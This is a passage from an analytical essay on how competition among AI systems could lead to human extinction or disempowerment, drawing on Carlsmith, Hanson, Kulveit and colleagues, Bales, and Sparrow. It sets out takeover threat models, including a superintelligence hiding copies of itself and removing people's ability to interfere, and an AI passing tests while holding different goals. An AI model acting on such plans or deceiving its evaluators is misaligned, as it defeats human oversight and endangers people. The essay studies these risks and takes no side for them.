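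An AI system that needed no workers, paid nothing to shareholders and could copy its rivals' improvements would be free of these limits. But a system owned by a corporation still has shareholders, and its rivals can copy its improvements too. A system's share of resources will therefore keep growing only if, in addition to having the necessary goals and abilities, it can keep what it earns and continue to outgrow its competitors.

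Grace gives further reasons to doubt that intelligence alone provides such an advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Much of a modern person's power comes from access to other people's knowledge, tools and trust, and society may not give AI systems the same access. But she accepts that AI systems could take power in the long run as they become more capable, if nothing else about their situation changes.

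## Whether competition favours goals without limits

Unbounded goals could become common even if few AI systems start with them. If those few grow faster and make more copies of themselves than other systems do, they could eventually outnumber the rest. Step 1 would then come true through selection, even though no developer wanted it.

The worry is that limits put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that stops when it has enough, waits for permission or spares a wetland gives up resources that a less scrupulous rival would take. It might not help if nearly all agents were moderate, because by the share formula a single agent that keeps growing faster than the rest will eventually hold most resources. But selection works this way only if copies and successors inherit an agent's limits, and if those limits slow its growth.

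### Bounded services under pressure

The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future in which limits are a normal part of business. In his account, advanced AI could consist of many services rather than a few agents with plans of their own. Each service would do a particular job, such as translating a contract or designing a protein, with a fixed budget and deadline. Such services could even improve AI itself. People would get superhuman results by combining them.

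Carlsmith's argument for AI catastrophe would not apply to such services, because it concerns only systems that make and carry out plans. A protein-design service could outperform every human chemist without making any plans about the wider world.

Competition would probably create the strongest pressure to remove the people who approve work as it passes between the services. If ten services each need a minute for their part of a job, and a person takes an hour to approve each result, removing the person makes the job about 60 times faster. A chain of services without people can behave like a single agent. If that chain is told to increase profits and given no limit, it has an unbounded goal even though none of its parts has one.

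How far the limits erode depends on how quickly somebody restores them. Suppose 0.1 per cent of bounded services lose their limits each year through carelessness or greed, and then grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest. If regulators find and shut down a tenth of the unlimited services each year, the unlimited share settles at about 1.4 per cent of the total. If regulators catch only 2 per cent a year, unlimited services eventually make up nearly all of the total. A single exception is therefore enough to erode the limits across the market only if exceptions spread faster than regulators remove them.

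Limits can also attract customers, since few people want an accounting program that might empty their accounts. After Carlsmith's public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, a listener argued more broadly that market competition rewards whatever people want to buy. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. AI systems that wanted staples and paperclips could trade with one another very efficiently without doing anything for people. Customers can therefore protect limits only while they have money to spend.

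### Copying a rival's strategy

Carlsmith's talk was about whether good values can survive competition, given that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. The main reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing argument, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano took from mathematics in 2019. The mathematical argument shows that the second player can't have a sure way to win games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

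Christiano applied the idea to people and misaligned AI systems. Suppose that people, with AI systems that serve them, hold 99 per cent of the world's resources, and misaligned systems hold the other 1 per cent. Whatever the misaligned systems do to gain influence, such as investing or building weapons, people and their AI systems can do the same with 99 times the resources. They should then keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long run. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so have no built-in disadvantage.

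People would not need to do the copying themselves. Carlsmith thinks human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but he separates the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, AI systems could compete on people's behalf and then hand over what they won.

This assumes that people can get AI systems to pursue what they value as easily as a rival can get them to pursue clicks. Carlsmith calls any extra difficulty an "alignment tax" and asks what problems would remain without it.

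An AI system that obeys its owner may have to carry out the owner's bad decisions. An owner who insists on founding a car company will fall behind a rival whose AI system is free to choose the best investment. Christiano answered that owners should ask for something more general, such as influence they can use later for whatever they want. He accepted that people who care less than others about the long term will have less influence over it.

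That concession matters for bounded goals. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, an agent that already has enough can copy a rival's growth, but it has no reason to unless it needs more resources to protect what it has.

### Races that everyone would rather stop

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which each country builds weapons because the other does, though both would be better off with fewer. Neither country has worse values or a built-in disadvantage. Both have a reason to sign a treaty ending the race, if they can trust each other to keep it.

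Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race of this kind on the largest possible scale. Colonists travel between stars in small craft called seeds. A seed that lands builds up local industry and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Let *x* be the distance a seed travels and *T* the time from one landing to the next. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive, the colonists at the front are those who solve

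$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1$$

Colonists at the front travel as fast as they can without dying out. Suppose one colony waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. Its neighbour launches 100 seeds after 80 years, of which one survives, and is now 20 years ahead. Competition at the front favours colonies that give up extra surviving seeds to leave sooner, until only one seed from each star survives on average. Those who fall behind rush to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

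A treaty could prevent this at the start, when the colonists still want the stars for other purposes. But Hanson's model also implies that after enough generations, the colonists at the front will mainly value whatever keeps them there. By then they would not want a treaty, so a race that began because the colonists failed to coordinate can become a conflict of values.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) explains that the chance to coordinate would end when the home economy's growth slows. While that economy is growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced missions to overtake early defectors. After that, defectors can get too far ahead for anyone to threaten or reward them. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

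The race might waste less than Hanson's model suggests. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its material into probes and uses the rest as fuel, the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

$$\frac{v}{c} = \sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

Using half the material as fuel gives 87 per cent of light speed, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5 per cent. Beyond that, burning more adds hardly any speed, and collisions with dust also limit speed. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed are tiny compared with the space a civilisation can reach. Racers at the speed limit might still launch extra probes for a small extra chance of winning. He also warns that groups separated by vast distances can no longer enforce agreements.

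### Locust-like values

The harder problem in Carlsmith's talk is agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them "locusts", though he came to regret the name as insulting. They would burn a galaxy as soon as they reached it if this got them to the next one slightly faster, perhaps by 1 per cent. Even a paperclip maximiser would find that senseless, because it wants galaxies to make paperclips.

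No treaty can stop a locust from racing. Suppose two civilisations can each reach 50 galaxies, but if they race, each burns 40 on the way and has only ten left to use. Two paperclip maximisers would agree to slow down, since 50 galaxies make more paperclips than ten. A locust counts burning the 40 galaxies as a success, so it gains nothing from the agreement. Refusing to race doesn't help either, because the locust will still race.

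The locusts' advantage depends on how much speed they gain from the burning. Suppose they and a rival civilisation start ten light-years apart in static space, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If the locusts travel 1 per cent faster, they eventually surround their rival and confine it to a sphere about 1,000 light-years across. If they are faster by only one part in a trillion, the sphere is about ten trillion light-years across. That is hundreds of times wider than the region anyone can ever reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Within the reachable region, the two sides would get almost equal shares.

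The figure of one part in a trillion comes from Carl Shulman, who made the argument in 2012. Assadi knew of no earlier argument of this kind when writing *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Shulman pointed out that a probe must carry an enormous amount of information anyway, so adding an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey might slow it by only a trillionth. The good civilisation could also copy the locusts' burning for as long as this gained it territory, and stop when few unclaimed galaxies remained.

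The good civilisation loses whatever it burns while copying this strategy, but the loss is small if Sandberg is right about the limits on speed. Gathering resources before setting out can also lead to an earlier arrival. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a target 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it arrives after 214 if it gathers resources nearby first. Agents that burn everything at once would give up this advantage, though an intelligent locust would presumably foresee this and wait.

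### Other built-in disadvantages

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail:

- *Moral rules.* An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing.
- *Harmful means.* The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny. An agent that cares about these things loses something by using the strategy, while its rival loses nothing.
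- *Something to protect.* A side that has to keep people alive must defend their air, food and climate, which a side made up of machines can ignore.
- *Changing values.* An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want saves the cost of checking them.
- *Persuasion.* Some values may spread more easily than others, whatever their merits.
- *Caution.* An agent that doesn't stop to think can act first, even if it would regret the result on reflection.

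Liberal societies have done well against their rivals for about a century. This might suggest that decency is no handicap, but Carlsmith thinks it is too little evidence about all possible political systems.

He admits that he can choose whichever rival causes good values the most trouble. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones, but the most dangerous rivals may never exist. He worries most about locusts, partly because agents could gradually become more like them. An agent that starts to value resources a little for their own sake may do slightly better than one that wants them only as a means to something else.

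### Whether values stop affecting who wins

Selection can't favour one set of values over another if agents with different values behave in the same way. Many people who work on AI safety expect such agents to behave alike once they can plan far enough ahead. For example, a pleasure-seeker who can't resist spending will end up poorer than a miser, but one who foresees this will save like a miser and enjoy the money later. Values would then "decouple" from competition, so whatever mix of values existed at that point could last indefinitely.

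The best objection is that agents must make sure their successors share their values, and this can slow them down. Imagine a careful company that spends a year designing and checking each new generation of AI, while a careless rival spends nine months. After 12 years, the careful company has produced 12 generations and the careless one 16. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the careless company's systems are now 16 times as capable as the careful company's.

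Selection of this kind would favour systems that are indifferent to what their successors want, and would work against any fixed goal, good or bad. A paperclip maximiser would also fall behind, because it would have to check that each new generation still wanted paperclips. The population would keep growing even if none of its members had growth as a final goal. That would be enough to support the many-system version of the argument, but it makes the classic paperclip story less likely.

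Assadi argues that machines could keep their values stable because they need not age or die, they can correct copying errors, and their owners could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. These methods work well for exact copies, but a successor may have a new design, and today's neural networks have no separate component containing their goals that could simply be moved into it. Competition is therefore most likely to change values while technology is improving quickly, and decoupling becomes more plausible once there is little left to redesign.

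### Attack and defence in space

An agent that grows slowly can keep what it has if defence takes few resources. In Hanson's 2008 model, travel between stars takes so many resources that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer than an invader would need to conquer it. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind. A few colonists who stayed could fill the surrounding region and hold it, so for a long time the region's character would depend on their values, which need not be the ones that competition at the front favoured.

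Sandberg adds that defenders might deter an invasion by threatening to destroy their own resources, so that the invader would lose what it had used in the attack and gain nothing. He notes that the threat may fail against an invader that wants something other than resources. It would be especially weak against locusts, which want the resources used up anyway.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack, and inferred that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less sure about space warfare than the people who tell him they are confident. Hanson himself makes an exception for long-range weapons, which might destroy a colony with few resources even though they could not capture it. The most efficient structures in space might also be large, slow and easy to hit.

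### Whether humanity has ever chosen its future

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This may already have happened with the spread of farming, his historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, a change that nobody chose for humanity or was in a position to stop.

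This raises a doubt about step 5, since people can't lose control of the future if they never had it. Assadi mentions some evidence of choice, such as the survival of certain constitutions and religions and many countries' strict limits on nuclear power. But he suspects that the modern era may be unusually free. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to settle on the fittest institutions, but both conditions could end.

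I think the doubt weakens the claim that humanity as a whole has ever steered its long-run course, but not the claim that people could lose a great deal. The farmers who replaced hunter-gatherers were also people, and their rulers still needed human workers and soldiers, whereas the winners of a competition among AI systems might not.

Assadi argues that humanity could choose its future under any of three conditions:

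- *A world government.* It could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. It would have to last, because even a million years is a small part of the time that remains.
- *Strong coordination without a single government.* Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves.
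- *A strong advantage for defence.* Until ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands could keep their way of life without competing with farmers.

States find coordination harder than fishers do, partly because nobody can force them to keep their promises. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land in that proportion and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new land to demand more later. One proposed solution is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce the agreement. Assadi warns that one side might sabotage the design, and cites a 2015 programming contest. The winner wrote innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear weapons that would let a country get credit for dismantling fake weapons.

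If *G* stands for a world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

$$P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G,\ \text{no } C)$$

If each condition has an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, the formula gives a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the minimum falls to 0.8 per cent. The formula assumes that humanity can't choose its future if all three conditions fail, and the result should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first. Assadi argues that only someone very confident about the conditions can dismiss the possibility, but he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

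### The claim that control must fail

A few writers go much further and claim that competition among the parts of an AI system will defeat any attempt at control. *Substrate Needs Convergence* sets out the theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually change artificial general intelligence so that it expands itself and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory covers machine ecosystems that can maintain themselves without people, and holds that none can be made safe, even in principle.

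*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises, without endorsing, the argument that no controller can predict everything a complex system will do to its surroundings, partly because a complete model would have to include the controller itself. In this argument, some unpredicted effects help the parts that produced them survive and spread, so those parts become more common over time. Machines also need different conditions from living things, so changes that suit the machines will tend to harm life.

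Selection through competition differs from instrumental convergence because no part of the system has to want resources or plan to get them. Bacteria similarly become resistant to antibiotics without planning to.

Most of the disagreement is about the premise that keeping the system to its original goals will always take more control than any system can have. A reply in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* denies this, arguing that control should become easier as a system gets more intelligent, because intelligence is what one needs to create and maintain protections. Engineers already keep failure rates low in very complicated systems, and their mistakes don't necessarily build on one another.

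Defenders of the argument answer with the example of jet aircraft. Engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but they don't control how air travel affects society, and some of those effects, such as military demand, have changed what engineers build. Another objection is that the defenders' reasoning would prove that humans must destroy themselves. They reply that people always have a reason to protect the living world because they depend on it, whereas machines would not.

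The premise needs a proof, which these examples don't supply. If each unwanted change leads on average to 0.9 further changes before somebody corrects it, the disturbance dies out after about ten changes in total, but if it leads to 1.1, the disturbance keeps growing. The argument has to show that disturbances would keep growing in every possible system, even one much better than people at finding errors. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that a system which must suppress harmful changes for ever could fail at some point. Whether it eventually does fail depends on how quickly the yearly risk of failure falls.

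### The price of holding competition back

Where agreement can't work, people could try to prevent the competition. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, new technology and military power. Somebody would have to enforce such rules everywhere, including against rivals that don't yet exist. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

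An authority that strong could become a tyranny, or it could be incompetent and block learning and experiment. People who favour central control tend to imagine the best version of it and may get a much worse one. Central control might not end the competition, because factions inside the government would still compete. Assadi also warns that efforts to stop an evolutionary future could fail or create serious risks.

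Timing makes the choice harder. If Hanson is right about the frontier, controls on settlement have to be in place before the first independent colonists leave, when people know least about whether such controls are necessary. But *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* warns that taking arguments like Phil Torres's too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. It replies to his Hobbesian account of life there, which it considers largely flawed.

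How much control is worth accepting also depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith thinks a locust world may be less bleak than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. But they would probably also fight constant wars and care little for the weak. He is optimistic that agreements can end many wasteful races, and he thinks the best futures will require restraining competition a good deal, at least competition from locust-like values.

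Banning only those values would take much less power than banning competition in general. But the authorities would have to recognise agents with those values before the agents became too strong to stop, and a patient one would have every reason to look like an ordinary saver.

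## Extinction, and survival without influence

According to Step 5, people die or lose all influence once agents with unbounded goals hold most of the world's resources. But one party can gain power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich while everyone else becomes healthier. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses this example to distinguish power-to, the ability to achieve things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to. AI systems could gain a great deal of power-to without harming anyone, so Step 5 needs an account of how their gains would kill people or take away their influence.

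### Routes to extinction

People could lose the land, energy and materials they live on because other buyers pay more for them. Suppose a hectare of farmland can grow £1,600 of wheat a year or produce £20,000 of electricity for computers. Unless the law protects farming, the owner would prefer to grow wheat only if its price rose more than twelvefold. People who have lost their wages to machines couldn't pay that price, and they could starve even though nobody wanted them to.

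Kulveit and colleagues describe human extinction as a possible end of their gradual scenario, in which people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast and entertainment and other products of cheap computing remain plentiful. They cite the "production web", in which automated companies deal mainly with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. His estimate is one person's judgement and is far above most others.

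Waste heat is another route, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds heat *h* to absorbed sunlight *S*, the temperature therefore rises by roughly the factor

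$$\left(1 + \frac{h}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

If industry produced a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, the surface would warm by about 7°C. If it produced as much heat as the Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 70°C. Energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would reach the first level in about 216 years and the second in about 294. At 30 per cent a year, it would reach them in about 24 and 33 years.

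The calculation leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour. It also applies only to new sources of heat, such as fusion or power beamed from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. An indifferent agent could avoid the problem by moving its industry into space, but it would do so to protect its machines, which may tolerate far more heat than people can.

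People are bystanders in both routes. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why a superintelligence might also treat people as an obstacle. They expect it to have a huge number of strange preferences, none of them best satisfied by people who are "happy and alive and free". But people could still build a second superintelligence, and the first would then have to share the universe's resources with it or might even lose to it. The first can't control how soon people might do this, so it has a reason to act early.

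In their account, a superintelligence would first hide copies of itself, then build factories that don't depend on people, and finally remove people's ability to interfere, for instance with nuclear weapons. It would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week, so they doubt it would let humanity die out slowly. A group of superintelligences would have the same reason to prevent newcomers, since every new member would reduce the others' shares.

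Most of this is a reason to disarm people, which does not require killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence might instead become so strong that no later rival could threaten it. Extinction follows if killing everyone takes fewer resources or is more reliable than guarding them for ever, or if the agent goes on to use up the Earth. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from MIRI by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

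*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) argues that extinction needs its own explanation, beyond evidence that AI could do great harm. People live in many different places and conditions, and some might adapt even after a worldwide disaster. In the paper's outline, extinction requires an AI-related hazard to cause real damage, the damage to spread, attempts to stop it to fail, civilisation to suffer a catastrophe, and efforts to survive or recover to fail. Each transition needs its own evidence. If there were six transitions, each with an even chance given the ones before, the probability of the whole sequence would be about 1.6 per cent.

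They warn against using a single multiplication of this kind for every case, because some transitions can happen together and different routes need different conditions. Unlike an accident, an agent that wanted people gone would also work to bring about every transition. Planetary heating is especially dangerous because it changes the whole atmosphere, so living far apart would not protect people as it does in a local disaster.

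### What it would cost to spare people

An agent able to expand into space might lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius *d*. The share that reaches the Earth is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}371}{2 \times 149{,}600{,}000}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}200{,}000{,}000}$$

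with both lengths in kilometres. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could let this light through and keep more than 99.9999999 per cent of the total. If it valued energy in proportion to its quantity, giving people's survival a weight of just one billionth of everything else would be enough to make this worthwhile.

The reply is that an agent that gives people no weight at all has no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. Yudkowsky has compared the request to spare humanity to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which is the same share of his wealth. The man doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks. The small share means that very slight concern for people would be enough, but it gives no reason to expect that concern. Systems trained on human writing may well acquire some, though it could be concern for the wrong thing, such as a recording of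 humanity instead of living people.

An agent that spares people also risks losing more than sunlight. If leaving people free carries a one-in-a-million risk that they build a rival that would take half of everything, the expected loss is one part in two million, about 1,100 times the loss from giving up the sunlight. An agent that gives people a weight of one billionth would not accept this, but it might still let them live under guard. Slight concern for people is therefore much more likely to preserve their lives than their freedom, and it could lead to disempowerment instead of extinction.

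Trade gives an agent a selfish reason to leave people alone. Bales points out that nations often gain more from trade than from war, because war harms even the winner. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation from people, who would have other AI systems on their side. If people had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first strike, the system might lose more than it gained by seizing the Earth.

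This protection depends on people still being able to help or threaten AI systems. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still gain from human work or fear human interference. Weaker systems can't take control, while stronger ones have little reason to rule people. A system above the zone might leave humanity in peace if its goals were modest, but one with an unbounded goal would still want the Earth's resources and would no longer need to trade for them.

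### Three kinds of disempowerment

People who survive can lose power in several ways, which Bales separates.

| Kind | What people lose | A case in which they keep much else |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Protection from somebody else's illegitimate power over them | A kind ruler they can't remove leaves them alone |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life for themselves | They still vote, but can't afford food or housing |
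| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the course of civilisation | They run the Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy |

Not all power over people is domination. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI system that ruled people for its own purposes would be much harder to defend, although he notes that, on one view, power that in fact benefits people doesn't dominate them.

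How much people lose depends largely on whether a system's goals are bounded. An unbounded goal gives the system a reason to extract all the work it can from people and to prevent even minor interference. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and seek power without limit, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

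He sets aside what happens when many systems with narrow goals act at once. Their combined effect might disempower people even if none of them aimed at it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* examines this possibility.

### Why institutions have served people

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people in order to function. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate, because nobody has seen a society without it.

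People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and most consumers can spend because they are paid to work. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to strangers because they all gain from doing so. If machines do the work, workers by default stop being paid, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

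Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system at little cost, whereas a person needs years of training, and employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. If students expect machines to do accounting soon, fewer of them will study it, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use machines.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that relies on taxes from skilled work has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to countries funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

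Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated police and soldiers would remove both dangers, and better surveillance would help the government stop protests before they started. Laws might also become so complicated that people could not understand or use them without an AI system's help.

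Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting those people's weaknesses. When only people spread ideas, a harmful one can do only limited damage, because a community it ruins stops passing it on. If AI systems can write, choose and repeat ideas among themselves, an idea that ruins people could keep spreading.

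Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a small example in early 2023, when it developed an emotional, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then produce a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

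### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems won't necessarily keep each other in check, because one can influence another for any purpose. The state can regulate the economy and public opinion can restrain the state, but tobacco companies also used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. As machines replace people, companies will have more money to spend on making that replacement legal and popular.

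A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the government could support them with money raised from AI companies. This would protect their income but make them dependent on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. They could not put pressure on the government by refusing to pay tax, and it could threaten to stop their payments.

A simple calculation shows how much such links could matter. Give people a starting influence of 100 points in each of the three systems, and suppose that each system alone would take away 2 points a year. Their influence would last 50 years. Now suppose that for every 10 points people have already lost across the systems, each system takes away one extra point a year. Total losses after *n* years are then

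$$L_n = 20\,(1.3^n - 1)$$

and all 300 points are gone after about 11 years. But if losses instead provoke resistance, so that people win back one point a year in each system for every 10 lost across the systems, the decline levels off at 20 of the 300 points.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička's August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, is mainly about the direction of that feedback. He objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, a society sliding towards disaster would see strikes, political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can make depositors withdraw their money and break it. Fear of AI might therefore cause upheaval long before AI systems could run society. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of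 technology as a door that inventors open, leaving people to decide whether to go through it.

This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but a weaker answer to the claim that people will lose their means of resisting. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most effective early, when the losses still look small. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that people may notice what is happening, but argue that people might still fail to stop it because each firm and country gains by going along.

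The same problem limits what faithful AI advisers could do. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can gain £5 million by removing people from its decisions, but each firm that does so imposes a total cost of £20 million, split equally among all the firms. A firm that does this alone gains almost £5 million, but if all of them do it, each loses £15 million. An honest adviser would warn every owner about this result, but would also have to tell each one that acting alone is profitable. The owners need an agreement, though AI advisers might make one much easier to negotiate and enforce.

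Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest that governments could require human oversight or tax AI revenue, and that AI delegates could represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind one that didn't. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough.

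By autumn 2026 the idea of gradual disempowerment had reached a general audience. In October CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it as possibly the hardest scenario to stop. In December *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warned readers of *TIME* that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines. The coverage supports Jedlička's point that people notice such changes, at least while people still write the news.

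### Which losses would be catastrophes

Extinction seems to be the clearest catastrophe, but some people dispute even that. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports meeting people in San Francisco who would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith discusses, counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity", so the death of every human would not necessarily destroy humanity's potential. Extinction would still kill everyone alive at the time, most of whom would presumably object.

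Carlsmith says that how bad disempowerment would be depends largely on what the AI systems would do with the future. Somebody who expects them to fill it with worthwhile lives will think people's loss of control is much less bad than somebody who expects paperclips will. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* holds that losing power is acceptable if a better and smarter system takes over. Another considers gradual disempowerment a real problem but not an existential threat by itself.

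Bales's three kinds have to be judged separately. Lasting incapacitation would be a catastrophe by almost any standard, since people could no longer make good lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. If people kept the Earth and AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, with its hundred billion or more stars, human life might go on as well as it ever has. Bales leaves open whether that would be a drastic loss, which depends on what the AI systems build elsewhere and on whether morality always demands that more resources go to good purposes. Domination could occur without the other two, and the question is then whether people should object to a ruler who treats them well.

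### Rule by a benevolent AI

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they should. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without being forced to respect the other's interests, even if it never does interfere. A pet with a kind owner can roam the house only as long as the owner permits it, and people under a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position.

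One objection is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and do it. Sparrow replies that a government is compatible with freedom only if citizens can both state their case and stop the government when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, and they would have a strong incentive to please it however well it behaved. A machine that could not want to harm people might escape Sparrow's argument, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong.

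Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither vote God out nor meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. People who would welcome such a God must reject one of the argument's premises, so they can't use the argument against a friendly AI.

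The comparison won't persuade people who would prefer a universe without a ruler, but it separates two worries. One is about living under unaccountable power, even if that power is certain to be good. The other is that people may be wrong about its goodness. God is good by definition in Luck's example, but people would have to judge an AI system from tests and past behaviour, and a system with different goals would have a strong incentive to pass those tests. Someone who rejects Sparrow's view of freedom can still refuse to hand over control because of the second worry, particularly if the handover couldn't be reversed.

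Whether people should deliberately entrust the future to AI became an active debate in late 2026, under the name "handover". Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She asks how they could ever establish that, and where most of humanity would get the chance to consent. She also thinks that even the hopeful versions of handover leave people few ways to be useful to one another.

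*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of what people might miss. A friend of Zhou's had never tried to complete the video game *Pokémon Blue* at record speed. After a couple of days of giving instructions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the friend held a world record for a run performed with software tools. Nobody interfered with anyone's choices, but people who value such records for the skill behind them may feel they have lost something. But a person who is ill or hungry may care much more about what a capable ruler could provide.

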